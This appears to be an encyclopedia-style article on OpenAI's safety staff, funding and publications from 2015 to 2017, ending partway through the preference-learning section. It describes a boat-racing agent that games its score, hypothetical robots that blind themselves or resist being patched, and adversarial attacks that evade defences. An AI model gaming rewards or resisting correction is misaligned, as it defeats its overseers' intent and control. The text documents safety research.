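# OpenAI's early safety work, 2015 to 2017: staff, research, open release and outside judgments

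## What was OpenAI when it was founded, and what did it promise about safety?

OpenAI, the maker of the chatbot ChatGPT, began in December 2015 as a non-profit research laboratory in San Francisco. Its co-chairs were Elon Musk, head of the car maker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, and Sam Altman, then president of Y Combinator, which funds and advises start-ups. Both had warned in public that advanced AI could destroy humanity. They presented OpenAI partly as a remedy, a laboratory with no shareholders that would publish its research and spread the technology widely. Over the next two years only a few of its staff worked on safety, and they published little. Observers disagreed at the time about how seriously OpenAI took safety. Emails and testimony made public between 2024 and 2026, many of them through Musk's lawsuit against the company, have added to that disagreement.

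### The field in 2015

The founders both wanted and feared artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do virtually every intellectual task a human can. Their announcement called it "human-level AI". OpenAI's 2018 Charter, a statement of principles, defined AGI in more economic terms, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Nobody had such a system in 2015. Deep learning, in which a program learns from large amounts of data instead of following hand-written rules for each task, had brought rapid gains in recognising images and speech. Even so, MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* said that reaching the intelligence of a toddler would take a good deal more.

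Most AI research was capabilities research, which aims to make AI systems more able, whatever the effect on safety. Safety research aims to keep AI systems from causing harm through accident, misuse or goals their makers did not intend. Alignment is the part of safety research that tries to make a system pursue what people intend. In *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), the blogger Scott Alexander explained the difficulty with the example of Google Maps, which has a simple job and is heavily tested but still occasionally routes a driver over a cliff. Google can fix such an error by patching the program. A much more capable system with a comparable flaw might work out that its makers had meant something else, but that would give it no reason to change. It might also try to stop them from patching it.

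The speed of progress determines how much time developers would have to find such flaws. A hard takeoff is a very fast jump from modest AI to AI far beyond human ability. In Alexander's example, a system as intelligent as a cow on 1 January is making superhuman discoveries by 1 February. He thought this possible because it took some twenty million years to get from horned cattle to hominids with spears, but only tens of thousands more to get from spears to nuclear weapons. He inferred that small changes in a brain can make an enormous practical difference. The analogy is loose, since much of the progress from spears to nuclear weapons came from accumulated culture and owed little to better brains. But if his conclusion holds, developers would learn little from testing the cow-level system about how its successor would behave a month later.

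A race, in which developers cut safety work so as not to be overtaken, makes this worse. Alexander imagined two developers: Dr. Good, who tests an AI for as long as it takes to be confident in it, and Dr. Amoral, who only wants to finish first. Dr. Amoral would win any fair contest because there is less work to do.

These ideas had reached a wide audience through *Superintelligence*, a 2014 book by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom. In October of that year Musk called AI humanity's "biggest existential threat", and in February 2015 Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman AI was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". The *Timeline of OpenAI* lists both remarks. Musk had also committed $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on the dangers of AI. The BBC's *Tech giants pledge $1bn for 'altruistic AI' venture, OpenAI* reports that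 the physicist Stephen Hawking had given a similar warning, though other experts thought the danger remote.

Google bought DeepMind, a London laboratory that explicitly aimed to build general intelligence, in 2014. Higginbotham (2015), in *Elon Musk, Amazon Create Artificial Intelligence Research Center*, wrote that much of the rest of the field worked at Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu, and at universities with close ties to business. These companies often published their papers, but commercial interests guided what they worked on.

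### The announcement of 11 December 2015

Greg Brockman, former chief technology officer of the payments company Stripe, and Ilya Sutskever, a deep-learning researcher from Google, introduced OpenAI in a short post on its website on 11 December 2015. The field's main technical conference was meeting in Montreal that week. *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015) reproduced the full post the same day on the Future of Life Institute's site.

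OpenAI was to be a non-profit that would advance AI in whatever way was "most likely to benefit humanity as a whole". Brockman and Sutskever argued that its researchers could concentrate on doing good if it didn't need to earn a return. Altman told a reporter that day that he hoped OpenAI, with "no fiduciary duty to shareholders", could work with a wide range of companies and universities, according to the World Economic Forum's *How can we ensure AI benefits humanity?* (2015).

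OpenAI's commitments to openness were weaker than its name suggests. It said it would "strongly encourage" its researchers to publish papers, blog posts or code, but not that it would require them to. It also said it would share any patents with the world. Brockman and Sutskever wrote nothing specific about releasing trained models.

Sutskever became research director and Brockman chief technology officer. The post lists seven other founding members: Wojciech Zaremba, John Schulman, Andrej Karpathy, Durk Kingma, Pamela Vagata, Trevor Blackwell and Vicki Cheung. These nine and the two co-chairs are the eleven people usually counted as founders. Pieter Abbeel, Yoshua Bengio, Alan Kay, Sergey Levine and Vishal Sikka were advisers.

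Judging by their careers up to 2015, none of the nine founding staff was a safety specialist. Popular Science's *New ‘OpenAI’ Artificial Intelligence Group Formed By Elon Musk, Peter Thiel* noted at the launch that Sutskever had worked with Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Ng, two of the best-known names in machine learning. Zaremba and Vagata came from the Facebook group led by Yann LeCun, another leader of the field. Blackwell was a roboticist who had built a two-legged robot that balanced as it moved, and Cheung had been one of the first engineers at the language-learning company Duolingo, according to *Only 4 of OpenAI’s 11 Founders Are Still With the Company* (2024). Karpathy worked on computer vision, Kingma on methods for training neural networks and generating data with them, and Schulman on reinforcement learning, which trains a system by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward.

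OpenAI's advisers were Abbeel and Levine, who researched robot learning; Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning; Kay, a pioneer of personal computing; and Sikka, who ran Infosys, an Indian technology company that also donated to OpenAI.

These people's fields in 2015 are a poor guide to what they cared about, and some of them later moved towards safety. Sutskever left OpenAI in 2024 and co-founded a company called Safe Superintelligence. But Altman had also been in contact with researchers who had a stronger interest in safety. Around July 2015 he arranged a dinner in Menlo Park, California, to discuss starting a laboratory. The *Timeline of OpenAI* lists Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Paul Christiano among the guests, and all three became prominent in safety research. The announcement does not list any of them as founders or advisers.

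### The $1 billion

The new laboratory's nine donors were Altman, Brockman, Musk, the investors Reid Hoffman, Jessica Livingston and Peter Thiel, Amazon's cloud-computing arm, Infosys, and Y Combinator's research group. Together they had "committed" $1 billion, of which OpenAI expected to spend "only a tiny fraction" over the next few years.

Several reporters wrote about the $1 billion commitment as if it had already been paid. Higginbotham described the money as "donated", and Fan (2015), in *Inside OpenAI*, called it initial funding. The journalist Steven Levy (2015), in *How Elon Musk and Y Combinator Plan to Stop Computers From Taking Over*, was more careful and described pledges "to be paid over a long time period".

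The non-profit never received most of the money. In March 2024, while answering Musk's lawsuit, OpenAI (2024) stated that it had raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from all other donors. These bounds do not give an exact sum, but if both are close to the actual amounts, the total was about $135 million, or roughly a seventh of the headline number. That total covers the non-profit's whole life up to 2024, and less was available in the first two years.

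Musk proposed the large pledge. Altman and Brockman had planned to raise $100 million, but Musk told them by email that this would look hopeless compared with what Google and Facebook were spending. *OpenAI reveals emails showing Elon Musk backed its plans* (Metz and Ghaffary, 2024) quotes his offer: "I will cover whatever anyone else doesn't provide." The pledge therefore depended heavily on Musk, who suspended his quarterly donations in 2017. Altman testified in 2026 that this left "an extremely short runway of cash", and that OpenAI raised just under $50 million in 2018 against a goal of $100 million, according to the trial coverage in *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*.

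OpenAI has an interest in how people see Musk's contribution, and its figures come from a legal dispute, but they are specific and fit the scale on which it operated. According to the *Timeline of OpenAI*, it spent $7.9 million on cloud computing in 2017, a large share of its budget, while DeepMind's expenses that year were $442 million. The size of OpenAI's early safety work is therefore better compared with that of a laboratory on OpenAI's actual budget than with that of one with a billion dollars.

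### Safety in the announcement

In the post's one plain warning, Brockman and Sutskever wrote that it was hard to grasp how much good human-level AI might do, and equally hard to grasp how much it could harm society "if built or used incorrectly". That phrase is broad enough to cover both design accidents and misuse. In response to the danger, they argued that because nobody could predict when human-level AI would arrive, the world would need a leading laboratory able to "prioritize a good outcome for all over its own self-interest". They hoped OpenAI would grow into one.

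The post describes no safety research, programme, team or budget. It names nobody as responsible for safety and gives no procedure for deciding that a result is too dangerous to publish. It does not mention alignment or the possibility that a system might resist correction. Some of these omissions mean little, because the post is short and sets out no research programme for capabilities either. The staff list is better evidence of what OpenAI was ready to do on its first day, and it consists of people who knew how to make AI systems work.

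Patrick Lin, a philosopher at California Polytechnic State University who studies the ethics of automation, questioned OpenAI's stated goal. "Who gets to define what the good outcome is?" he asked in an article that the Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2015) excerpted. He added that things could still go wrong without a profit motive. On launch day, Higginbotham complained that the group included nobody from government and no activists from communities that biased software had already harmed.

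Safety became more explicit in OpenAI's later descriptions of itself. The mission on its 2016 tax form, transcribed by the programmer Simon Willison, includes the aim to "help the world build safe AI technology". A later version of its website, from when it was still a non-profit, describes OpenAI as "discovering and enacting the path to safe artificial general intelligence". The December 2015 post had no similar statement and mentioned safety by name only once, in the word "safely".

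### "As is possible safely"

In the text that Conn copied on 11 December, Brockman and Sutskever wrote that AI should be an extension of individual human wills and "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely". The post now on the company's website (OpenAI, 2015) omits "safely" and reads "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible". It is still dated 11 December 2015 and has no note of a revision. The change removes safety as a limit on how widely AI should spread, leaving only what is possible as a limit. No form of the word "safe" remains in the post.

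The longer wording was certainly the original. Popular Science quoted it moments after the post went up. Durusau (2015), in *Introducing OpenAI*, copied the full text, including the extra word, into a blog post time-stamped 11:55 that night. AFP's wire story of 12 December, *Tech titans pledge $1 bn for artificial intelligence research* (2015), also includes the word.

The earliest reliably timed quotation without it is in SiliconANGLE's *Elon Musk and others spend $1B on establishing not-for-profit artificial intelligence firm* (2015), last updated at 22:40 Eastern time on 13 December. The shorter form also appears in bit-tech's *Tech giants form non-profit OpenAI group* (2015) on the morning of 14 December, Bushell-Embling's *Tech leaders found $1bn OpenAI organisation* (2015) on 15 December, and Alexander's essay on 17 December. It is unlikely that several writers dropped the same word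 by accident and all matched the wording of OpenAI's present page. OpenAI therefore most likely made the edit on the weekend of 12 and 13 December, within about two days of the launch.

Two quotations fit this dating less well. The Kurzweil Library's *Musk, others commit $1 billion to non-profit AI research company* (2015) has the shorter wording under the date 11 December, but its quotation joins separate parts of the post, and the date may be that of the event rather than of the writing. Future Timeline's *OpenAI* (2015) still had "safely" on 16 December, presumably from an earlier copy. Quotations can therefore date the edit only roughly. An archived snapshot of OpenAI's own page from that weekend would be better evidence.

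There is no good evidence of why OpenAI made the change. On 8 December Musk told the other founders that the opening summary mattered because people would quote it widely, and Altman then reworked the draft. Their attention to these lines makes a careless deletion somewhat less likely, but OpenAI may have been either changing its policy or fixing an awkward phrase. The page has also had routine edits. Copies from 11 December include an email address and an older Twitter handle that are no longer there.

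This deletion is easy to confuse with one made about a decade later in a different text. Gioino (2026) reported in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* that OpenAI also removed "safely" from its formal mission statement when it restructured into a for-profit company.

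## How many people at OpenAI worked on safety, and who were they?

In July 2017, nineteen months after OpenAI launched, its safety team consisted of Dario Amodei, who led it, and Paul Christiano. They expected a third researcher within weeks. About 55 people worked at OpenAI by then, so the team made up a little under 4% of the staff. That share can more than double under a broader definition of safety work.

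### Arrivals in 2016 and 2017

Christiano arrived first, as an intern. OpenAI's *Team update*, an early staff announcement, introduced him as a Berkeley doctoral student who had written about AI safety. The same post announced that Jie Tang, an engineer, had joined. Tang later co-wrote the staff announcement of August 2016, so Christiano must have arrived before then.

Amodei recalled in a 2017 interview with 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, that he had joined OpenAI around July 2016 (Wiblin 2017, *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world*). He had a doctorate in physics and had come to AI through speech recognition, first at the Chinese company Baidu and then at Google Brain, one of Google's AI research groups. In August 2016 OpenAI introduced him as a lead author of the speech system Deep Speech 2 and a main co-author of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a research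 agenda he had written with Christiano and four others. He appears to have been OpenAI's first full-time safety researcher, which would mean the laboratory had none for its first seven months.

OpenAI's next staff announcement, the *Team update* of January 2017, began by describing its team of 45 as "pushing the frontier of AI capabilities". It listed Christiano among seven former interns who had become full-time staff. It also introduced fifteen other newcomers, none of whose profiles used the word "safety". Their previous work included robots, data systems, computer vision and optimisation theory.

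Tom Brown, a programmer who had co-founded a start-up called Grouper, was one of the fifteen. Within about six months he had co-written a paper on learning goals from human preferences with Amodei, Christiano and three DeepMind researchers.

In its tax return for 2016, OpenAI included "building a safety team" among the year's accomplishments. It listed this after the release of a software toolkit, several papers, a conference and new computing infrastructure. The full list is on Siviq, a website that republishes non-profits' tax returns. Judging by the staff announcements, the team was Amodei and Christiano, and Christiano was an intern for at least part of the year.

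It is uncertain who the third researcher was, but Geoffrey Irving is a plausible candidate. In the July 2017 interview, Amodei called Irving a friend and praised his work on using neural networks to prove theorems, but did not call him a colleague. Irving later wrote in *Why I joined AISI* that he had led OpenAI's Reflection Team, but he gave no starting date. His slides for an April 2019 talk, *Safety at OpenAI*, divide the organisation into capability, safety and policy, and name four teams, apparently all on the safety side: Reflection, Clarity, Foresight and Robustness. In mid-2017, Amodei's team had been the only safety team.

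### What the safety lead did

Amodei told Wiblin that he mainly worked on safety. Most of this was technical research, but the team also did what he called "a little bit of strategy stuff", working out how AI laboratories could cooperate with one another and with policymakers. Brockman handled most of OpenAI's hiring, and Amodei said he had little to do with it "except on the safety side".

He required candidates to have a deep interest in safety and very strong machine-learning skills, and OpenAI did not lower its technical standard for them. He said many people had the interest but too few had the skills.

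Part of the job was persuading colleagues at OpenAI. Amodei said that most of them worried about safety or at least thought it worth considering, but many doubted that anyone could do useful work on it yet. He hoped that published results would change their minds. Some colleagues came to see how safety research could be done, but others told him that the work was ordinary machine learning and that they could not see its connection to AGI.

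He also helped with the machine-learning side of Universe, OpenAI's software for training AI systems on thousands of browser games, though this work was only partly about safety. He wanted to use Universe as a test bed where researchers could train a system on one racing game, move it to another and watch how it misbehaved. But the way the software communicated with the games made training difficult. By July 2017 OpenAI was scaling the project back and looking for a replacement, so the safety team had lost a tool it had planned to use.

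Amodei (2017) credits two people outside the team in his January slides, *Opportunities for Practical Safety Research in OpenAI Universe*. He thanks Andrej Karpathy for help with a demonstration of safe exploration, which means letting a system try new actions without causing damage. For an example of a system exploiting a badly chosen goal, he cites a blog post he wrote with Jack Clark, a former Bloomberg journalist who ran OpenAI's communications.

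Amodei said in the interview that few people had done more than Christiano to promote clear thinking about AI safety and to tie it to current systems. Christiano led alignment research and stayed until 2021, according to Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026). The article reported his return in September 2026 as a director of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that oversees the company's safety practices. It dates his time at OpenAI from 2017, which leaves out his internship.

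### Total staff and spending

As a non-profit, OpenAI had to file a public tax return, Form 990, every year. Its 2016 return lists 52 employees, more than the 45 people OpenAI announced in January 2017 after months of hiring. The return's number can be higher because it is the "total number of individuals employed in calendar year", as the wording on OpenAI's 2020 return shows, and so includes people who had left by December. The staff announcements and Amodei's estimate count staff at a particular moment, so they are better for calculating the share who worked on safety.

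The number of staff in December 2017 is uncertain. Amodei estimated about 55 in July, and the return for 2018, in Siviq's *Openai Foundation Fka Openai Inc*, gives a total of 113 people over that whole year. That total includes everyone who stayed on from December into January, so the number at the end of 2017 cannot have been much higher than 113.

OpenAI spent $11.2 million in 2016, including $7.1 million on pay and benefits and $2.3 million on cloud computing. In 2017 it spent $28.7 million, according to *Openai Inc*, a page in ProPublica's database of non-profit tax returns. The returns do not list safety spending separately. In March 2017, Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, announced a large grant to OpenAI. It wrote in *OpenAI — General Support* (2017) that most of the laboratory's work was on "advancing the state of the art in technical AI research", but gave no percentage.

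It is possible to set a ceiling on what the safety team earned. Besides directors, officers and key employees, the form lists the five highest-paid staff. Neither Amodei nor Christiano is on the list for 2016 or 2017. The lowest-paid of the five received $172,917 in 2016 and $424,231 in 2017, so the two men cannot have earned more than twice those amounts between them:

- 2016: 2 × $172,917 = $345,834, or 3.1% of total spending
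- 2017: 2 × $424,231 = $848,462, or 3.0% of total spending

These figures are upper limits on pay, and actual pay was probably lower. They leave out benefits, office costs and computing for safety experiments, as well as the third researcher and anyone else who worked on safety part of the time.

### How the count depends on the rule

Amodei gave two numbers in the same interview. Early on, he said that the safety team was "so far, myself and Paul Christiano". Later, when Wiblin suggested that about 5% of the staff worked on safety, Amodei answered that "three or four people" were actively doing technical work on it, which is 5.5% or 7.3% of 55 people. The two numbers are compatible if the second included Brown, who had just co-written a safety paper, or the researcher who was about to start.

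The strictest reasonable count includes only people whose main job was safety research. A wider one would add researchers on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a machine-learning system fail, such as a road sign changed so that a self-driving car misreads it. Amodei considered adversarial examples a safety problem with practical consequences, and OpenAI employed one of the best-known researchers on them, Ian Goodfellow. *Timeline of OpenAI* dates the announcement of his hiring to 31 March 2016. He returned to Google after eleven months, according to Metz (2018), in *AI researchers earning over $1m at non-profit organisations*, and so had left by about February 2017. Amodei still called him "my colleague" in July 2017, presumably in a loose sense.

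Whether Goodfellow's research counts as safety work affects the estimate of safety spending more than the headcount. OpenAI paid him $808,243 for his ten months there in 2016, including a signing bonus. That was about 11% of OpenAI's pay and benefits that year, and far more than Amodei and Christiano could have earned together. But Goodfellow was also famous for a method of generating realistic images, and OpenAI may have hired him for that.

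The count could also include capabilities researchers who helped write safety papers. John Schulman, one of the founders, co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, and Brown co-wrote the paper on human preferences. Counting each of them as a full safety researcher is generous, since one paper takes up only part of a person's time.

The last group is policy staff. Clark joined in 2016 as Strategy and Communications Director and was Policy Director by 2018. Irving's 2019 slides describe the purpose of policy work as making the wider world "friendly to safety", partly by avoiding races between laboratories. By that description, policy is a kind of safety work, though not research, so Clark could be counted, but policy was only part of his job in 2016 and 2017.

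Each row of the table adds a group to the row above it. The percentages are the number of people divided by 45 for January 2017 and by 55 for July.

| Who counts | January 2017 (45 staff) | July 2017 (about 55 staff) |
|---|---|---|
| Safety research as main job | 2 (Amodei, Christiano): 4.4% | 2 (Amodei, Christiano): 3.6% |
| + adversarial examples | 3 (adds Goodfellow, about to leave): 6.7% | 2 (no addition known): 3.6% |
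| + capabilities researchers who had co-written safety papers | 4 (adds Schulman): 8.9% | 4 (adds Schulman, Brown): 7.3% |
| + policy | 5 (adds Clark): 11.1% | 5 (adds Clark): 9.1% |
| Unknown | Safety interns | Safety interns; name of the third safety researcher |

The lower rows are minimums, because other staff may have contributed to safety papers. Amodei also mentioned interns from Stuart Russell's Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley but did not say how many. In December 2017 the team had at least three members if the third researcher arrived as planned and nobody left, but neither the team's size nor OpenAI's total staff is known well enough to calculate a percentage.

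A range of 4% to 9% for July 2017 is therefore fair, and Amodei's "three or four people" falls in the middle of it. The numbers are too small to show much of a trend. The strict share fell between January and July because OpenAI hired about ten more people, none of whom joined the safety team, but one more safety researcher would have brought it back above 5%.

Counting safety staff separately from capabilities staff is useful because counting all 55 people would not distinguish OpenAI from a laboratory with no interest in safety. Amodei himself separated those who cared about safety from those who were "actively" working on it. But he also said that OpenAI's general view was that safety researchers had to be at the forefront of AI, both to do the work well and to be able to apply it to the final system. On that view, the capabilities researchers were contributing to safety too, and they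 may have been.

### Did Amodei lead the safety team?

Some people describe Amodei as the former head of OpenAI's safety team. Critics say this title is misleading on its own, because readers will assume that safety was his main job throughout his time there. He spent his last years at OpenAI running its main capabilities research, including the work on GPT-2 and GPT-3, the large language models that preceded ChatGPT. Defenders reply that the description is true because he did lead the safety team.

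The dates explain most of the disagreement. According to his LinkedIn profile, Amodei led the safety team from 2016 to 2018. He then became director of research and later vice president of research, and led the effort to build the two models. OpenAI's tax returns are consistent with this. The 2018 return lists him as Research Director, the same title as Sutskever, and includes him among the five highest-paid staff for the first time, at $384,167. The return covers the whole year, so it does not show the month his job changed. He was a vice president when OpenAI (2020) announced in December 2020 that he was leaving.

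The title is accurate up to the end of 2017, although he led a tiny team. It leaves out more than half of his four and a half years at OpenAI. He may have kept some responsibility for safety research after 2018, in which case the title would cover a little more of his time there, but still not all of it.

In 2017 Amodei told Wiblin that he was not trying to slow AI progress and that his work might speed it up slightly, "although that's probably a minor effect". Some critics treat his work on GPT-3 as evidence of poor judgement about safety, but that dispute is about whether it was wise to build the model, which his job title in 2016 and 2017 does not settle.

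## What safety research did OpenAI publish in its first two years?

By December 2017 OpenAI's staff had written or co-written nine publications on safety: four papers, three blog posts and two releases of code. Four concern accidents and badly specified goals. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) set out a research agenda. *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (OpenAI, 2016) described a game-playing agent that exploited a flaw in its scoring. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) described training agents on people's judgements of their behaviour, and *Gathering human feedback* (OpenAI, 2017) introduced free code for the same technique.

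The other five concern adversarial examples. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016) dealt with attacks that work through a camera. *Breaking things is easy* (Goodfellow and Papernot, 2016) presented cleverhans, a software library for testing how vulnerable a system is. In 2017, OpenAI's *Adversarial attacks on neural network policies* extended the attacks to game-playing agents, its *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* explained the subject to a wider audience, and its *Robust adversarial inputs* showed images that fool a classifier from many distances and angles.

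| Date | Work | Form | Lead institution | OpenAI's share of authors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 June 2016 | *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* | Paper | Google Brain | 1 of 6 |
| 8 July 2016 | *Adversarial examples in the physical world* | Paper | Google Brain | 1 of 3 |
| By 16 December 2016 | cleverhans, with *Breaking things is easy* | Code | OpenAI and Penn State | 1 of 2 |
| 21 December 2016 | *Faulty reward functions in the wild* | Post | OpenAI | 2 of 2 |
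| 8 February 2017 | *Adversarial attacks on neural network policies* | Paper | UC Berkeley | At least 2 of 5 |
| 24 February 2017 | *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* | Post | OpenAI | At least 3 of 6 |
| 12 June 2017 | *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* | Paper | OpenAI, with DeepMind | 3 of 6 |
| 17 July 2017 | *Robust adversarial inputs* | Post | OpenAI | In-house |
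| 3 August 2017 | RL-Teacher, with *Gathering human feedback* | Code | OpenAI | In-house |

The table includes works that have at least one OpenAI author and are mainly about harm from accidents, attacks or wrong goals. The lead institution is the first author's, except where two institutions shared the work. The table has no separate entries for posts that only announce a listed paper, and it excludes talks, interviews and personal blogs.

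Some papers are hard to classify as safety research. In October 2016 Goodfellow and four co-authors published a method for training a model on sensitive records without exposing them. The *Timeline of OpenAI* labels that paper "safety", but the method protects the people whose data go into a system and has little to do with how the system behaves. A May 2016 paper on text classification used adversarial changes to the input, but mainly to make the classifier more accurate. A stricter rule could also exclude all the work on adversarial examples, leaving four items, since Amodei and colleagues treated security as a separate subject from accidents. The table includes that work because OpenAI called adversarial examples "a concrete problem in AI safety".

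OpenAI staff had at least 7 of the 20 author credits on the four papers, and only the paper on human preferences had a first author from OpenAI. OpenAI published no more safety research in its first two years after 3 August 2017. The next safety publication in the *Timeline of OpenAI* is a report on malicious uses of AI, which OpenAI co-wrote in February 2018.

There is no complete list of OpenAI's papers from these years, but the *Timeline of OpenAI* and its discussion page, *Talk:Timeline of OpenAI*, together name 30 papers up to December 2017. The four papers are 13% of that total, or 7% if only the two on accidents and goals count. The true percentages are probably lower, because the lists leave out papers on other subjects, such as the one on OpenAI Gym, the laboratory's toolkit for reinforcement learning. The share was similar among the 25 items published on OpenAI's blog between 11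 November 2016 and 5 June 2017, of which three (12%) were about safety.

### Concrete Problems in AI Safety

OpenAI had a small part in the most widely cited agenda on the list. Schulman was the only author listed under OpenAI. Amodei, Chris Olah and Dan Mané were at Google Brain, Jacob Steinhardt was at Stanford, and Christiano gave Berkeley as his affiliation. Christiano and Brockman wrote in OpenAI's *Concrete AI safety problems* (2016) that Google Brain researchers had led the work. Olah announced the paper for Google the following day in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion* (2016). Amodei moved to OpenAI within weeks of the paper's publication, which probably helps explain why people associate the agenda with OpenAI.

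The paper is about accidents. An accident happens when a designer has some objective in mind and the system produces harmful results that the designer did not expect. Deliberate misuse is therefore outside its scope. Amodei and colleagues thought that arguments about superintelligent machines often became speculative and imprecise, and that researchers could study the same kinds of failure in existing systems. They illustrated five problems with an imaginary robot that cleans an office:

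- Negative side effects: the robot knocks over a vase because this lets it clean faster. Its objective covers cleaning and gives no weight to anything else in the room.
- Reward hacking: a robot that earns reward when it sees no mess switches off its own vision, or covers the mess with something it cannot see through.
- Scalable oversight: the robot should throw away sweet wrappers and put aside a stray phone. People could tell it what to do with each object, but they do not have time to answer every question, so it has to behave well on the basis of a few answers.
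- Safe exploration: the robot needs to try out different ways of mopping, but it should never try putting a wet mop in an electrical socket.
- Distributional shift: methods that the robot learned in an office could be dangerous on a factory floor.

Side effects and reward hacking come from a wrong objective. Oversight is a problem when the designer has the right objective but checking it takes too many resources. Unsafe exploration and distributional shift can happen even with a correct objective, if the system has learned too little or learned from unsuitable data. Amodei and colleagues expected all five to matter more as reinforcement learning improved, and as systems worked in more complicated surroundings and acted directly on the world instead of advising people.

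The paper reviews earlier research and suggests experiments, but reports no new ones. It also works through possible solutions, many of which turn out to have faults. An obvious way to discourage side effects is to penalise the robot for any difference between the room's present state and its starting state, but the robot would then have a reason to stop everyone else from changing the room too. A better version compares what happens when the robot acts with what would have happened if it had done nothing. This fails when doing nothing is dangerous, for example if the robot is carrying a heavy box and suddenly stops.

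Another idea is to limit the robot's influence over its surroundings. Information theory has a measure of this called empowerment, roughly the amount of information that an agent's actions can pass into its future surroundings. But a button that cuts off power to a million homes can only be pressed or not pressed, so it adds just one bit of empowerment. A robot penalized for empowerment might also destroy a vase to remove its own option of breaking it later. Amodei and colleagues offered these ideas as starting points for research, not as solutions.

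Christiano and Brockman wrote in June 2016 that researchers had already begun to build some of the five problems into OpenAI Gym. In 2024, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* described the list as a commonly cited taxonomy and compared three of the problems with real-world cases to look for difficulties that existing frameworks did not adequately address.

### The boat race

OpenAI's first safety publication written entirely by its own staff was a short post by Clark and Amodei on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Players are supposed to finish the course quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points only for hitting targets along the route. OpenAI's researchers assumed a high score would mean good racing and put the game into an internal benchmark.

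The agent found a lagoon with three targets that reappeared after being hit. It circled there, timing its turns to hit each target as soon as the target reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but it scored on average 20% more than human players.

This was reward hacking in a working system. Amodei and his co-authors had illustrated the problem six months earlier with an imaginary robot. The agent had learned to maximise the number it was given, as the training intended, but the researchers had wrongly assumed what that number measured.

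DeepMind (2020) explained the result in terms of reward shaping, which is giving an agent small rewards on the way to a goal so that it learns faster. Shaping can change which strategy is best unless the rewards are "potential-based", meaning they depend only on changes in some measure of progress. Suppose a boat gains one point for every metre it moves forward along the course and loses one for every metre it moves back. A full circle then earns nothing. In CoastRunners, each circle earned points because the targets reappeared.

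Clark and Amodei suggested several remedies. An agent could imitate human players, nearly all of whom would try to finish the race. People could rate its behaviour, and even a little feedback of this kind might have stopped it from circling. It could also learn from many racing games what such games usually reward. With this last method, they pointed out, an agent that had practised on games with a small penalty for leaving the road might treat leaving it as unimportant where the stakes were higher.

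The post describes one agent in one game, so it gives no indication of how often such failures occur. It does show that even experienced researchers can choose a plausible score that rewards absurd behaviour.

### Adversarial examples

In a well-known demonstration, researchers changed a photograph of a panda too slightly for people to notice, and an image classifier then labeled it a gibbon with high confidence. Earlier work had assumed that an attacker could feed a file directly into the classifier. Goodfellow and two Google researchers found that the attack could also work after the altered image was printed and photographed. In one example, a classifier given a smartphone photograph of a printed picture of a washing machine labeled it a safe.

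The February 2017 paper applied similar attacks to agents trained by reinforcement learning. Changes too small for a person to see could make an agent playing Pong move its paddle down when it should have moved it up. Five months later, OpenAI made images that fooled classifiers at varied scales and viewing angles. The work answered a claim, published a week earlier, that self-driving cars would be hard to deceive because they see an object from many positions.

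OpenAI said it treated this as safety research because researchers could work on the problem immediately and because it showed that even simple systems behave in ways their designers do not intend. In its February post, OpenAI reported that every defence it had tested failed against some attack. Most attacks use the classifier's gradient, which shows how a tiny change to each part of an image would alter the output. Some defences hide the gradient, for example by having the classifier give only its top answer without probabilities, but this does not remove the weak points. An attacker can train a substitute classifier on the defended one's answers, find images that fool the substitute, and use them against the original.

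These failures are less closely linked to alignment than the boat race is, because they need an attacker. But Clark and Amodei identified one connection in their post. If a neural network supplies an agent's reward, the agent may reach unusual situations that the network wrongly values highly, and it will then learn to seek them out. The paper on human preferences used a reward network of this kind.

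### Learning a goal from comparisons

Christiano, Amodei and Brown wrote this paper with Jan Leike, Miljan Martic and Shane Legg of DeepMind. Brown had moved to Google Brain by the time they presented it at a conference in December 2017, but according to a footnote, he did the work at OpenAI. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) called the paper "representative" of the safety team's work. Leike, Martic and Legg announced it for DeepMind in *Learning through human feedback* (2017).

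As in CoastRunners, the problem is specifying the reward. Reinforcement learning needs a numerical reward, and for many tasks nobody knows how to write one. A designer would struggle to express "scramble an egg" as a formula over a robot's sensor readings. The robot could copy a person instead, but this does not work if its body is very unlike a human one. Having a person score everything the robot does would be impractical, because training takes hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. Christiano and colleagues therefore had people judge a small sample of behaviour and trained a reward model, a neural network that predicts those judgements, to score the rest.

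The process runs as a loop:

1. The agent acts in its environment, at first randomly. A neural network called the policy chooses its actions.
2. The software selects pairs of short clips of the agent's behaviour, each one to two seconds long.
3. A person watches both clips and chooses the better one, or clicks "tie" or "can't tell".
4. The reward model trains on all the comparisons so far. It learns to give higher rewards to the behaviour in clips that people preferred.
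5. The policy trains by ordinary reinforcement learning to collect as much predicted reward as possible. This changes the agent's behaviour, and the new behaviour supplies new clips.

The steps run at the same time, so the agent does not have to wait for a person. The researchers normally trained three reward models on different samples of the comparisons and averaged their results. To choose which pairs to show people, the software drew ten times as many as it needed and picked those on which the three models' predictions differed most.

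#### The formula and a worked example

The reward model gives a number to every step in a clip. Let R(A) be the sum of those numbers over clip A, and R(B) the sum over clip B. The predicted probability that a person prefers A is

P(A preferred) = exp R(A) / [exp R(A) + exp R(B)]

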